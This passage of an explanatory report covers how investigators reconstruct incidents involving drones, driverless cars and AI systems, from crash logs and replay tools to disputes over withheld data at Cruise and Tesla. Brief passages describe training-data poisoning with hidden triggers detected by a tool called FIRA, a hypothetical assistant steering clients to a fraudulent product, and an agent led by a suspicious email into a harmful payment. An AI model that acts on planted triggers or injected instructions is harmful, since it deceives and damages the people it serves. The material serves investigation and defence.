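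Encryption doesn't prove who wrote a log. Anyone who captures the drone can use the public key stored on it to encrypt a forged log. The drone therefore has to sign its entries too, and a court would have to consider whether the captor could have extracted the signing key from the hardware. A hash of the log that reached an outside party before the crash would be stronger evidence.

The targeting software is harder to protect than the log. The drone uses its terrain images and recognition model throughout the flight, so it needs the key that decrypts them. A designer can store that key in working memory and nowhere else on the drone, so that it disappears when the power fails. An enemy might still recover it from a drone that lands intact with its battery connected.

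Automatic erasure removes the data altogether. A hard landing, a long loss of contact or a switch that detects someone opening the case might trigger it. Overwriting a full 64 GB card at 170 MB a second would take more than six minutes, which is too long for a crashing drone. It is much faster to encrypt everything from the start and then erase the only key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

Once the drone's memory is erased, nobody can recover the record, including the owner, even under a court order. The sensors that trigger erasure cannot distinguish a crash that killed a bystander from a crash behind enemy lines, so they also erase records when an inquiry most needs them. A commander who wanted to hide an unlawful attack could explain the blank memory as a normal security measure.

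The two methods can work together. The drone could erase the key to its maps and targeting software when it crashes, and leave behind a log that only headquarters can unlock. The enemy would learn little from the wreck, and the evidence would still exist if the two sides ever cooperated. Civil drones face no enemy, so there is less reason to keep their data secret, but ASSURE found that some small models encode their flight data, which makes it harder to recover after an accident.

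### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 km from the front. It was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone that looks like a model aeroplane. It failed to get past an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

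*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city found cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas. The fatal drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings.

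The Nvidia computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could see terrain images, which the drone compared with landmarks below to stay on course. They also read code that showed the kinds of target it was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. From this they concluded that people had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software was meant to choose the exact target when it arrived. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

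The target-recognition code is much better evidence than the missing antenna or the Jetson, because a drone that was only flying to fixed coordinates would not need to recognise propane tanks. A drone without an antenna has no radio pilot, but it may be flying to fixed coordinates, as much older weapons do. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but it also describes another Russian drone, the V2U, that used a Jetson to match camera images against stored terrain when GPS was jammed. A Jetson could therefore be there only for navigation.

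If the officials described the code accurately, someone chose particular classes of object, trained the software on them and loaded it onto a weapon that no operator could recall after launch. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, and that they did not know why Russia chose those targets.

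Outsiders can check only part of this. Times reporters saw debris from two drones that had not exploded and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the Times article shows no wreckage from the drone used in the fatal attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the unencrypted computers came both from that attack and from intact test drones. The account of what was on them still comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia.

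The readable code is proof of what the hardware could do, though DroneXL calls it "proof of what the hardware was doing". The published accounts mention images and code but no flight log, and they do not explain whether the drone kept one, whether the explosion destroyed it or whether Ukraine is withholding it. Without a log, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the software had selected a target before the drone hit the wall. Even Kramer's account says only that the target was "most likely" propane tanks.

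The deaths may have happened because the drone failed to detect the building, detected it too late, or turned towards something it mistook for a tank. In the first two cases the navigation failed, and a drone with no target recognition could have hit the same wall. In the third, the targeting software caused the crash. A human pilot might have avoided all three, so the lack of a pilot may have mattered more than how the drone chose a target. A few decision records from the last ten seconds would probably show which of these happened, and a computer worth several hundred dollars could have written them to a $15 memory card.

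Even less is public about the people responsible. The public evidence does not show who approved the flight, which unit launched the drone, what the commanders knew about civilians near the petrol station, or whether earlier tests had shown that the drone flew into buildings. Even a perfect log from the drone might not answer those questions. The mission file and the launch crew's records would be much more useful, but if they exist, they are in Russia.

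Russia may also lack data it wants from the flight. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes to fix them, according to DroneXL. A drone without a transmitter sends no test data home, and Ukrainian investigators collected the computers, so its developers would have to rely on reconnaissance footage or reports of the damage.

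People outside Russia know so much about the design because the developers did not encrypt the targeting code. If they had, investigators would have known only that the vehicle carried a camera and a commercial computer but no antenna, which would not have been enough to show that the software chose its own targets. Developers who read the coverage now have an obvious reason to encrypt the next version.

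### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A similar question arose in Libya six years earlier, but the evidence was much weaker. In March 2020 the UN-backed government's forces began a Turkish-supported offensive near Tripoli against troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes, as an example of the autonomous weapons involved. The panel wrote that the operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

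The panel's wording does not support news reports that this was the first time a robot had killed people on its own initiative. The panel says that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" attacked the convoys, so remotely piloted drones may have carried out some or all of the attacks. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel does not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for students of the law of war, reproduces the passage with a 2021 article by the journalist James Vincent that examines it.

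Experts still disagree about what happened. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Vincent that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies in London, replied that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to tell which weapon caused any given death.

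A captured Kargu-2 would not necessarily end the dispute over whether it chose its own target, even if investigators could read all its software. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have piloted them by radio. A Kargu-2, however, can either follow an operator's commands or steer itself by camera, and as Kallenborn observed, it looks the same in both cases. Its code would confirm only that it could choose a target, which its manufacturer already advertises. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need the log entry for the control mode at the moment of the attack, or the control station's record of the operator's last command. The panel's description of the attacks includes neither.

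## Reconstructing an incident from records

Investigators need other evidence to explain an accident, even when the log is complete. They preserve the data, put every source on the same clock, build one timeline and compare it with the physical evidence. Then they test rival explanations, if possible by replay (running the recorded inputs through the same software again). The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is an unusually well-documented example. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental software was driving, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

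### Preserving the data and aligning the clocks

An investigation often starts late, because somebody has to notice the harm first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of the evidence may be gone by the time an investigation begins, so investigators should first collect whatever will disappear soonest.

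Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort the evidence from an AI system into nine layers by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the AI processor comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The model's assembled input and its messages to outside tools come next. Logs are fifth, and the model's weights and training data come last. The longest-lasting evidence is often the best guide to the cause, but the developer usually holds it. The customer who first notices the harm may have nothing but logs, and those exist only if someone had switched logging on.

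After a drone incident, investigators first stop anyone from flying the drone again, since a new flight could overwrite the old log. They then copy the memory, compute a hash of the copy and leave the original alone.

Next, investigators have to align the clocks. An event that two recorders captured shows how far apart their clocks were, and a second shows whether the gap was changing. Suppose a doorbell camera filmed the garden drone making a delivery and, an hour later, the same drone's collision. If the camera's clock was 2.0 seconds ahead of the drone's at the delivery and 2.3 seconds ahead at the collision, an entry halfway between them needs a correction of 2.15 seconds. In Tempe, the NTSB counted the seconds before and after the impact.

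### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and a playback of the sensor recordings. Investigators used both to build a timeline. Radar made the first detection, and all the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
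|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
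| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new entry | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

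The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never identified her as crossing. Whenever her classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

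An investigator needs the whole sequence to see this. The entry at 2.5 seconds, read alone, describes a bicycle in the next lane that poses no danger. A recorder saving an entry every two seconds, as the draft ethical black box suggests for short-range sensors, would have captured at most three of these moments.

The software suppressed braking because Uber was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking too abruptly, the software waited for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her that the wait had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres in that time. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard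 to soften the impact.

Some details remain uncertain even in a record this good. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report on the driving software, notes a slight communication delay, so it is unclear from the data whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. Its text gives the first classification as an unknown object, but its timeline begins 0.4 seconds earlier with a radar detection classified as a vehicle. The final report follows the timeline. Labelling each entry with the sensor that produced it makes such errors easier to catch.

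### Checking the log against other evidence

Most of this record came from Uber, which had an interest in the outcome. Volvo's control modules separately stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the NTSB found that the two sources agreed on how the car had moved. This is good evidence for the speeds, but it does not confirm how the software classified the woman, because Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems were off and recorded nothing about her.

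The car lost only about 2 mph in the 0.7 seconds after it hit her. Volvo's airbag module had a threshold for sudden deceleration of 7 mph lost in one second, so this fatal collision fell well below it. The module tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the impact, when it detected that the car might be leaving the road. Investigators attributed this to the car's second contact with the woman.

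The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet connected to the driving system. The tablet's data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Video from a camera facing her showed that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. The phone was out of the camera's view, but police obtained records from the streaming provider that showed her account playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash was at 9:58. The streaming records alone would not prove that she was watching, but combined with the video they make what she told investigators very hard to believe.

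The forward-facing video could have misled investigators in the driver's favour. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes it seem that nobody could have seen her sooner. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better than the video suggested. Police then dressed an officer in similar dark clothes, gave her a bicycle and drove the same car towards her. The driver in this test could see the officer from 637 feet away.

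That driver was expecting a pedestrian and moving at only 5 mph, so the test probably overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have noticed one. But even half that distance would have given an attentive driver nearly five seconds to react at 45 mph.

### Testing rival explanations

The NTSB could rule out some causes quickly. Its inspection found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no sensor failures. That left the software's design, the lack of a backup and the operator's inattention, any of which might have contributed. To find out how much each mattered, investigators ask what would have happened if only that factor had been different.

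Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in showing that its system worked. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more credible.

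Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. However, Uber was testing its own repairs, and the version combined several of them with unrelated changes, so the result doesn't show which change would have saved her.

The answer to a what-if question also depends on what else stays the same. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software began to suppress braking. If the car had immediately braked at its maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and the woman had still been in the way, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit in place the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph.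 Removing the one-second wait would therefore have helped much more if Uber had also removed the limit on braking build-up.

### What the car could not record

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs were also contributing factors.

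The evidence about Uber came mainly from interviews and company documents. In autumn 2017 the company replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its software did not account for them.

Uber could have checked on its operators by reviewing the video from inside the cars, but the cars' own records could not show whether anyone did. Managers said they reviewed it occasionally, usually after someone had reported a problem, but Uber could not document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and the camera could record her habits on every trip.

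Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend preserving technical logs together with organisational records, such as design changes, lists of assumed risks, and who had to approve or escalate a decision. If Uber had kept no record of its spot-checks and disciplinary cases, investigators might have examined only the operator and the software.

### From a crash back to the program

The Tempe investigators had Uber's engineers to explain the software, but a drone's owner usually has only a flight log. The log shows how the aircraft moved, not which parts of the program were running. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool that modifies the autopilot before the flight so that the program also logs its own execution.

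In one test of MAYDAY, a drone picks up a parcel and its operator raises a setting that determines how strongly the drone corrects its speed. The drone flies straight without trouble, then turns 90 degrees, loses control and crashes. MAYDAY finds the controller that went wrong first, the one for horizontal velocity, and traces the faulty values back through the program's log to the new setting. The autopilot had accepted that setting more than 9,000 control cycles earlier without checking whether it was within a safe range. MAYDAY narrows the search to 89 lines of code, and a person then finds where the check is missing.

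Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on 10 simulated accidents, all caused by real bugs in ArduPilot. It narrowed each search to between 22 and 137 lines of code, which always included the bug. Two standard bug-finding programs found none of the bugs. MAYDAY delayed the autopilot's control tasks by 3.32% on average and produced 1.3 GB of logs in 30 minutes, slightly more than compressed video at 5 Mbit/s.

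All ten accidents involved the kind of bug that MAYDAY looks for, so the test does not show how it would handle a broken motor or a false GPS signal. MAYDAY also needs the source code and an intact log. Even after the bugs were found, four of the ten were only partly fixed. ArduPilot's developers replied that checking every setting might make the program too large for some small autopilot boards.

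Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, took a different approach: replaying a flight with one condition changed. In their main example, an attacker raises a similar setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for several days without trouble, until it has to turn sharply in a strong gust and crashes. A replay has to include the gust, but most drones cannot measure wind. RVPlayer estimates it from the drone's motion:

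outside disturbance ≈ measured acceleration − acceleration predicted from the motors

It saves this estimate often when the prediction is poor and rarely when it is good. In the example, this took 0.17 GB a day, compared with 4.04 GB for the built-in log.

When the researchers replayed the flight without the attacker's change, the drone did not crash. It also stayed up when they removed the wind, but it still crashed when they removed an unrelated settings change. The crash therefore required both the attacker's change and the wind. Calling the attacker's change the "root cause" reflects a judgement that delivery drones should be able to cope with wind.

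RVPlayer automates the search by trying many combinations of changes and looking for the smallest one that prevents the crash. The combination must also leave the earlier part of the flight unchanged, which rules out solutions such as switching the drone off.

Choi and colleagues tested 1,194 attacks using four real vehicles, two virtual ones and five recordings of automated driving. They report that RVPlayer identified the cause every time, without false accusations, but they did not design the attacks to evade it. The method also needs the vehicle and its log after the crash, which excludes most one-way drones. If a normal replay fails to reproduce the accident, RVPlayer infers that someone fed false data to a sensor, but a poor model of the vehicle might also make the replay fail.

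Unlike the previous two tools, FIRA searches inside a neural network. Huang and colleagues designed it to send the most important parts of a drone's model over a slow link. An attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training so that it fails when it meets a hidden trigger. After a crash, according to Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, FIRA reconstructs a timeline and analyses the model's behaviour for signs of such a trigger. It does not need the drone's source code, so it is more practical than MAYDAY for an outside investigator.

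Georgia Tech also says FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from mechanical and environmental failures. The published tests are weak support for this, because they included only crashes caused by tampered models.

### Where replay breaks down

A replay can differ from the original event even when the software and the main inputs are the same. Suppose the garden drone's planner runs every 50 milliseconds and uses the latest camera frame. If a frame showing the person arrived just after the planner started a run, that run used the previous frame. A log that contains both frames but not their arrival times cannot show which one the planner used, so the replay might use the newer frame and stop the drone when the real one kept descending.

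Randomness causes similar problems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list factors that may affect the replay of an AI system, including the model version, the random seed, the state of its tools and documents, and any provider updates. The order in which a computer adds numbers can also matter, because it rounds the results. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small difference can occasionally change a model's next word. Du and Chen therefore run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

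If investigators cannot replay a run exactly, they can repeat it many times with and without a suspected cause. Suppose an agent makes a harmful payment in 18 of 20 runs with a suspicious email in its input, and in 2 of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that the email makes the payment more likely, but it does not prove that the email caused the original payment, since the agent sometimes makes the payment without it.

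In a what-if replay, the recorded inputs stop matching the simulated vehicle's position as soon as it does something different from the real one. In the Uber test, the crash data could show when the new software would start to brake. Once it braked, the car would have been further back than the real one, and its sensors would have recorded a different scene. Somebody has to simulate that scene and decide how the pedestrian would have reacted. RVPlayer can apply the same gust to a drone on a new path, but a camera-guided drone would also need images that nobody recorded.

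Replay can also fail to show why a neural network gave a particular output. The Tempe record shows that the software classified a woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. The NTSB explains the consequences of these changes well, but explains their cause less clearly. In one place it says that because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross.

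An investigator with access to the model could remove the bicycle from the sensor data, run the software again and see whether "pedestrian" appeared. If it did, that would show that the bicycle influenced the result, but it would not be the kind of reason a human driver could give.

### Dividing the cause among several machines

When several machines contribute to an accident, removing one of them may not change the outcome. Suppose two warehouse controllers each order a robot forward, either order alone is enough to injure a worker, and both arrive. A what-if test that removes one order at a time clears both controllers, because the remaining order would still have injured the worker.

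AUDITA, the system that Du and Chen presented in August 2026, is designed for such cases. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. The system first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then looks for the smallest set of commands that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, sometimes while holding other facts at their actual values. Each command in the set gets the grade

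1 ÷ (commands changed + other facts held fixed)

The two controllers each get ½, because both orders would have to change to prevent the accident. A supervisor who should have sent a stop command and didn't can also receive a grade. Before reporting a cause, AUDITA replays the incident without it to check that the risk of harm falls. If the accident had required both orders, each controller would get 1, so the grades are not shares of the blame and an insurer could not turn them directly into percentages.

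Du and Chen tested AUDITA on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, using three sets of 480 cases, and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. The version of AUDITA that does not need to know the right answers had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model asked to judge who was at fault. AUDITA made no errors on simulated robot accidents based on the patterns in 42 public accident records. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while the language-model judges always named someone.

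The researchers built the benchmark and defined its correct grades by the same theory of causation that AUDITA uses, so the perfect score shows only that the program calculates what they intended. It does not show that a court or an engineer would agree with the grades. The researchers have not yet tested AUDITA on physical robots. On 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, no better than the language-model judges, which scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. Most of AUDITA's advantage therefore seems to come from replay.

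The finding of fault also depends on the rules each machine was supposed to follow. When the researchers changed only those rules and kept the causal facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

Incidents involving swarms are even harder to reconstruct because they have more candidate causes. An exact calculation takes about one second for eight candidates, and the time doubles with each additional one. If the doubling continued, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. A swarm of 50 drones exchanging messages every second would produce far more than 30 candidates, so investigators would have to narrow the list first.

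Drones in a swarm also influence one another without sending messages. One might swerve around a tree, a second swerve to avoid the first, and a third swerve to avoid the second and hit someone. AUDITA would have no record of a message connecting these movements. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, the system failed to assign some of the responsibility but did not assign any wrongly. For a real swarm, investigators would need the messages and also each drone's position and detected objects, recorded on a common clock.

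### Three levels of access

An investigator's access to the system determines how far they can take these methods. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access and apply them to their hypothetical AI assistant, which steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product.

| Access | What the investigator has | What it permits | Finding in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|---|
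| White box | The model's weights, training data and settings | Comparing model versions, looking for hidden triggers, tracing behaviour to training data | The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence |
| Grey box | Logs, prompts, stored documents and tool records, but not the model's internals | Matching logs, reconstructing an injected instruction, replaying the parts within reach | The firm finds that the corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, with medium confidence |
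| Black box | Inputs, outputs and timing | Testing the system from outside or building an imitation of it | A regulator shows a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it, with low confidence |

The researchers acknowledge that the levels are a rough guide, and they have not tested the scheme on a collection of real investigations. Even with white-box access, methods that trace behaviour to training data are often approximate, so their results can suggest a cause but not prove it. The party with the best access may also have the most to hide. In the imagined case, the provider's high-confidence finding is about its own model, and the regulator cannot check it.

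Real cases often fall between the levels. In Tempe, the NTSB had detailed logs and a full description of the software's design, but it relied on Uber to run the new version. The Ukrainian officials who examined the drones in Zaporizhzhia could read the targeting code, which outside investigators rarely can, but no flight log has become public.

The regulator in the imagined case also learns that the provider has since updated the assistant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want systems to produce a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output to the exact model version, settings and stored documents behind it. Until providers offer this, a regulator should ask the provider early for the version that was running at the time, and ask it to keep a copy.

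## Who holds the record, who may read it, and how long it is kept

The party that built or ran a machine usually holds its logs and the history of who has handled them. Investigators have to rely on that party, just as a regulator relies on an AI company to keep an old version of its software. After an accident, the party holding the logs is often under investigation, and it can affect the result without forging anything. The company behind the garden drone, for example, could send a clip that ends before the impact, search the wrong server or hand over millions of unlabelled numbers. Hash chains help expose altered entries, but they don't ensure that a company searches in the right place.

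Recorders overwrite old data and companies delete it on a schedule, so somebody has to save the data after an incident. In US courts, the duty to preserve evidence applies when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable, according to a ruling that the law firm Sidley (2025) summarises. A drone company that hears of an injury should therefore copy the log that day, without waiting for a lawyer's letter.

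The saved copy also has to cover enough time, because a short clip may show an impact but not the minutes before it. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, a family alleges that BNSF Railway kept less than three minutes of video from a train that killed a woman walking on the track.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

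By the morning after the crash, Cruise's staff had a 45-second video that showed its car dragging a pedestrian. The first clip they received lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise's staff planned to rely on the video to disclose it. They tried to play the video in the meetings but did not mention the dragging, and the firm found that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

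| Authority | Its complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Cruise misrepresented the safety of its vehicles, and the footage shown left out the dragging | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise left out the dragging when it described the crash | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Written crash reports left out the dragging | $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 |
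| US Department of Justice | Cruise filed a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution, November 2024 |

The three payments, about $2.1 million in total, were penalties for what Cruise told the authorities, not for how the taxi drove. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in its home state. The recording was good, but the regulators depended on Cruise to show it to them. An official with a right to copy the video directly could have watched it without relying on a video call.

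### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, the police and a bereaved family could not get the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

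The car then packed its video and sensor data into a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, sent it to the company and marked its own copy for deletion. This is standard practice for Teslas, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. An automatic upload protects the data if the wreck burns, but this one left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

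Corporal David Riso, a highway patrol investigator, asked Tesla for help. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated a letter for him to send. Tesla responded with call logs and an owner's manual but did not send the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony when other evidence contradicted it. Powering on the computer could have started a software update that overwrote the snapshot.

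*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), a now-public order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what followed. The family sued in April 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers for two identifiers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the highway patrol, which still had them. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that Tesla had received it after the crash.

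Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker known online as greentheonly found the key data within minutes, working in a coffee shop from an exact copy of the computer's memory.

The video he made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 mph, the car would have reached them in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recording helped the company, because an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Electrek also reports that Autopilot stayed on even though the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering.

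The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour outright, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She could impose these sanctions only if Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, if this had harmed the plaintiffs' case and if a milder sanction would not be enough. She found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. She also found no harm to their case, because they had all the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what recovering the data had cost them. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct a cover-up, which goes further than her finding.

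Her decision follows from the legal test, but the test has an awkward effect. The sanction was mild because the experts' success meant that Tesla's failure did little lasting damage. If the experts had failed, the plaintiffs would probably never have learned that Tesla had the snapshot, and Tesla would not have been sanctioned.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the evidence about the missing data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant", according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Nobody can measure how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury, but a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably mattered a great deal.

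Tesla has appealed, and business groups supported it in a July 2026 brief. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash. It contests Tesla's liability and the punitive damages, but not the findings about the data. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending, and no ruling has been reported since.

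A Florida state judge treated Tesla more harshly in a separate fatal crash case, finding that the company "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test records and related material in July 2025, in a format the judge called "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

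Outside access can also clear a manufacturer, and more people will believe an outside investigator than the company's own engineers. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Police drone logs

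People have a reason to fight for the record of a crash, but routine logs get less attention. US police drones are an example. Many of them have a pilot, but departments are automating them. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers they needed to do this, according to Techdirt's *police drones*.

AH Datalytics' *About the data* explains that no US law requires a national register of police drone flights. The company gathers the logs that agencies publish. By 3 September 2026, its *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* covered 294,652 flights by 182 agencies in 32 states. The company calls every count "a floor" because agencies choose which flights to publish. We can't tell from the waivers how many agencies publish nothing, because some waiver holders may not be flying yet.

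San Francisco publishes more than most cities, under a city surveillance ordinance. AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* lists 7,481 flights between May 2024 and June 2026. About 27% have no description of the event, and about 12% have no case number. Lipton and Hussain (2026) count more than 3,500 flights in the first five months of 2026, or about 23 a day, in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*. The published log gives dates but no take-off times, so a resident who saw a drone at nine in the evening could not tell which of that day's flights it was.

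The stated purposes have become less specific too. In September 2025 the San Francisco Police Department replaced free-text reasons with a few fixed categories to collect the data more systematically. A flight on 11 April 2026 is listed under the purpose "Criminal Investigation" with the description "DEMO / PROTEST". Searches for missing people are also listed as criminal investigations, and several flights are described only as "MISC". Free-text reasons could also be vague. In 2024 the department logged flights over large gatherings as a "command authorized special event", according to Gazetteer SF.

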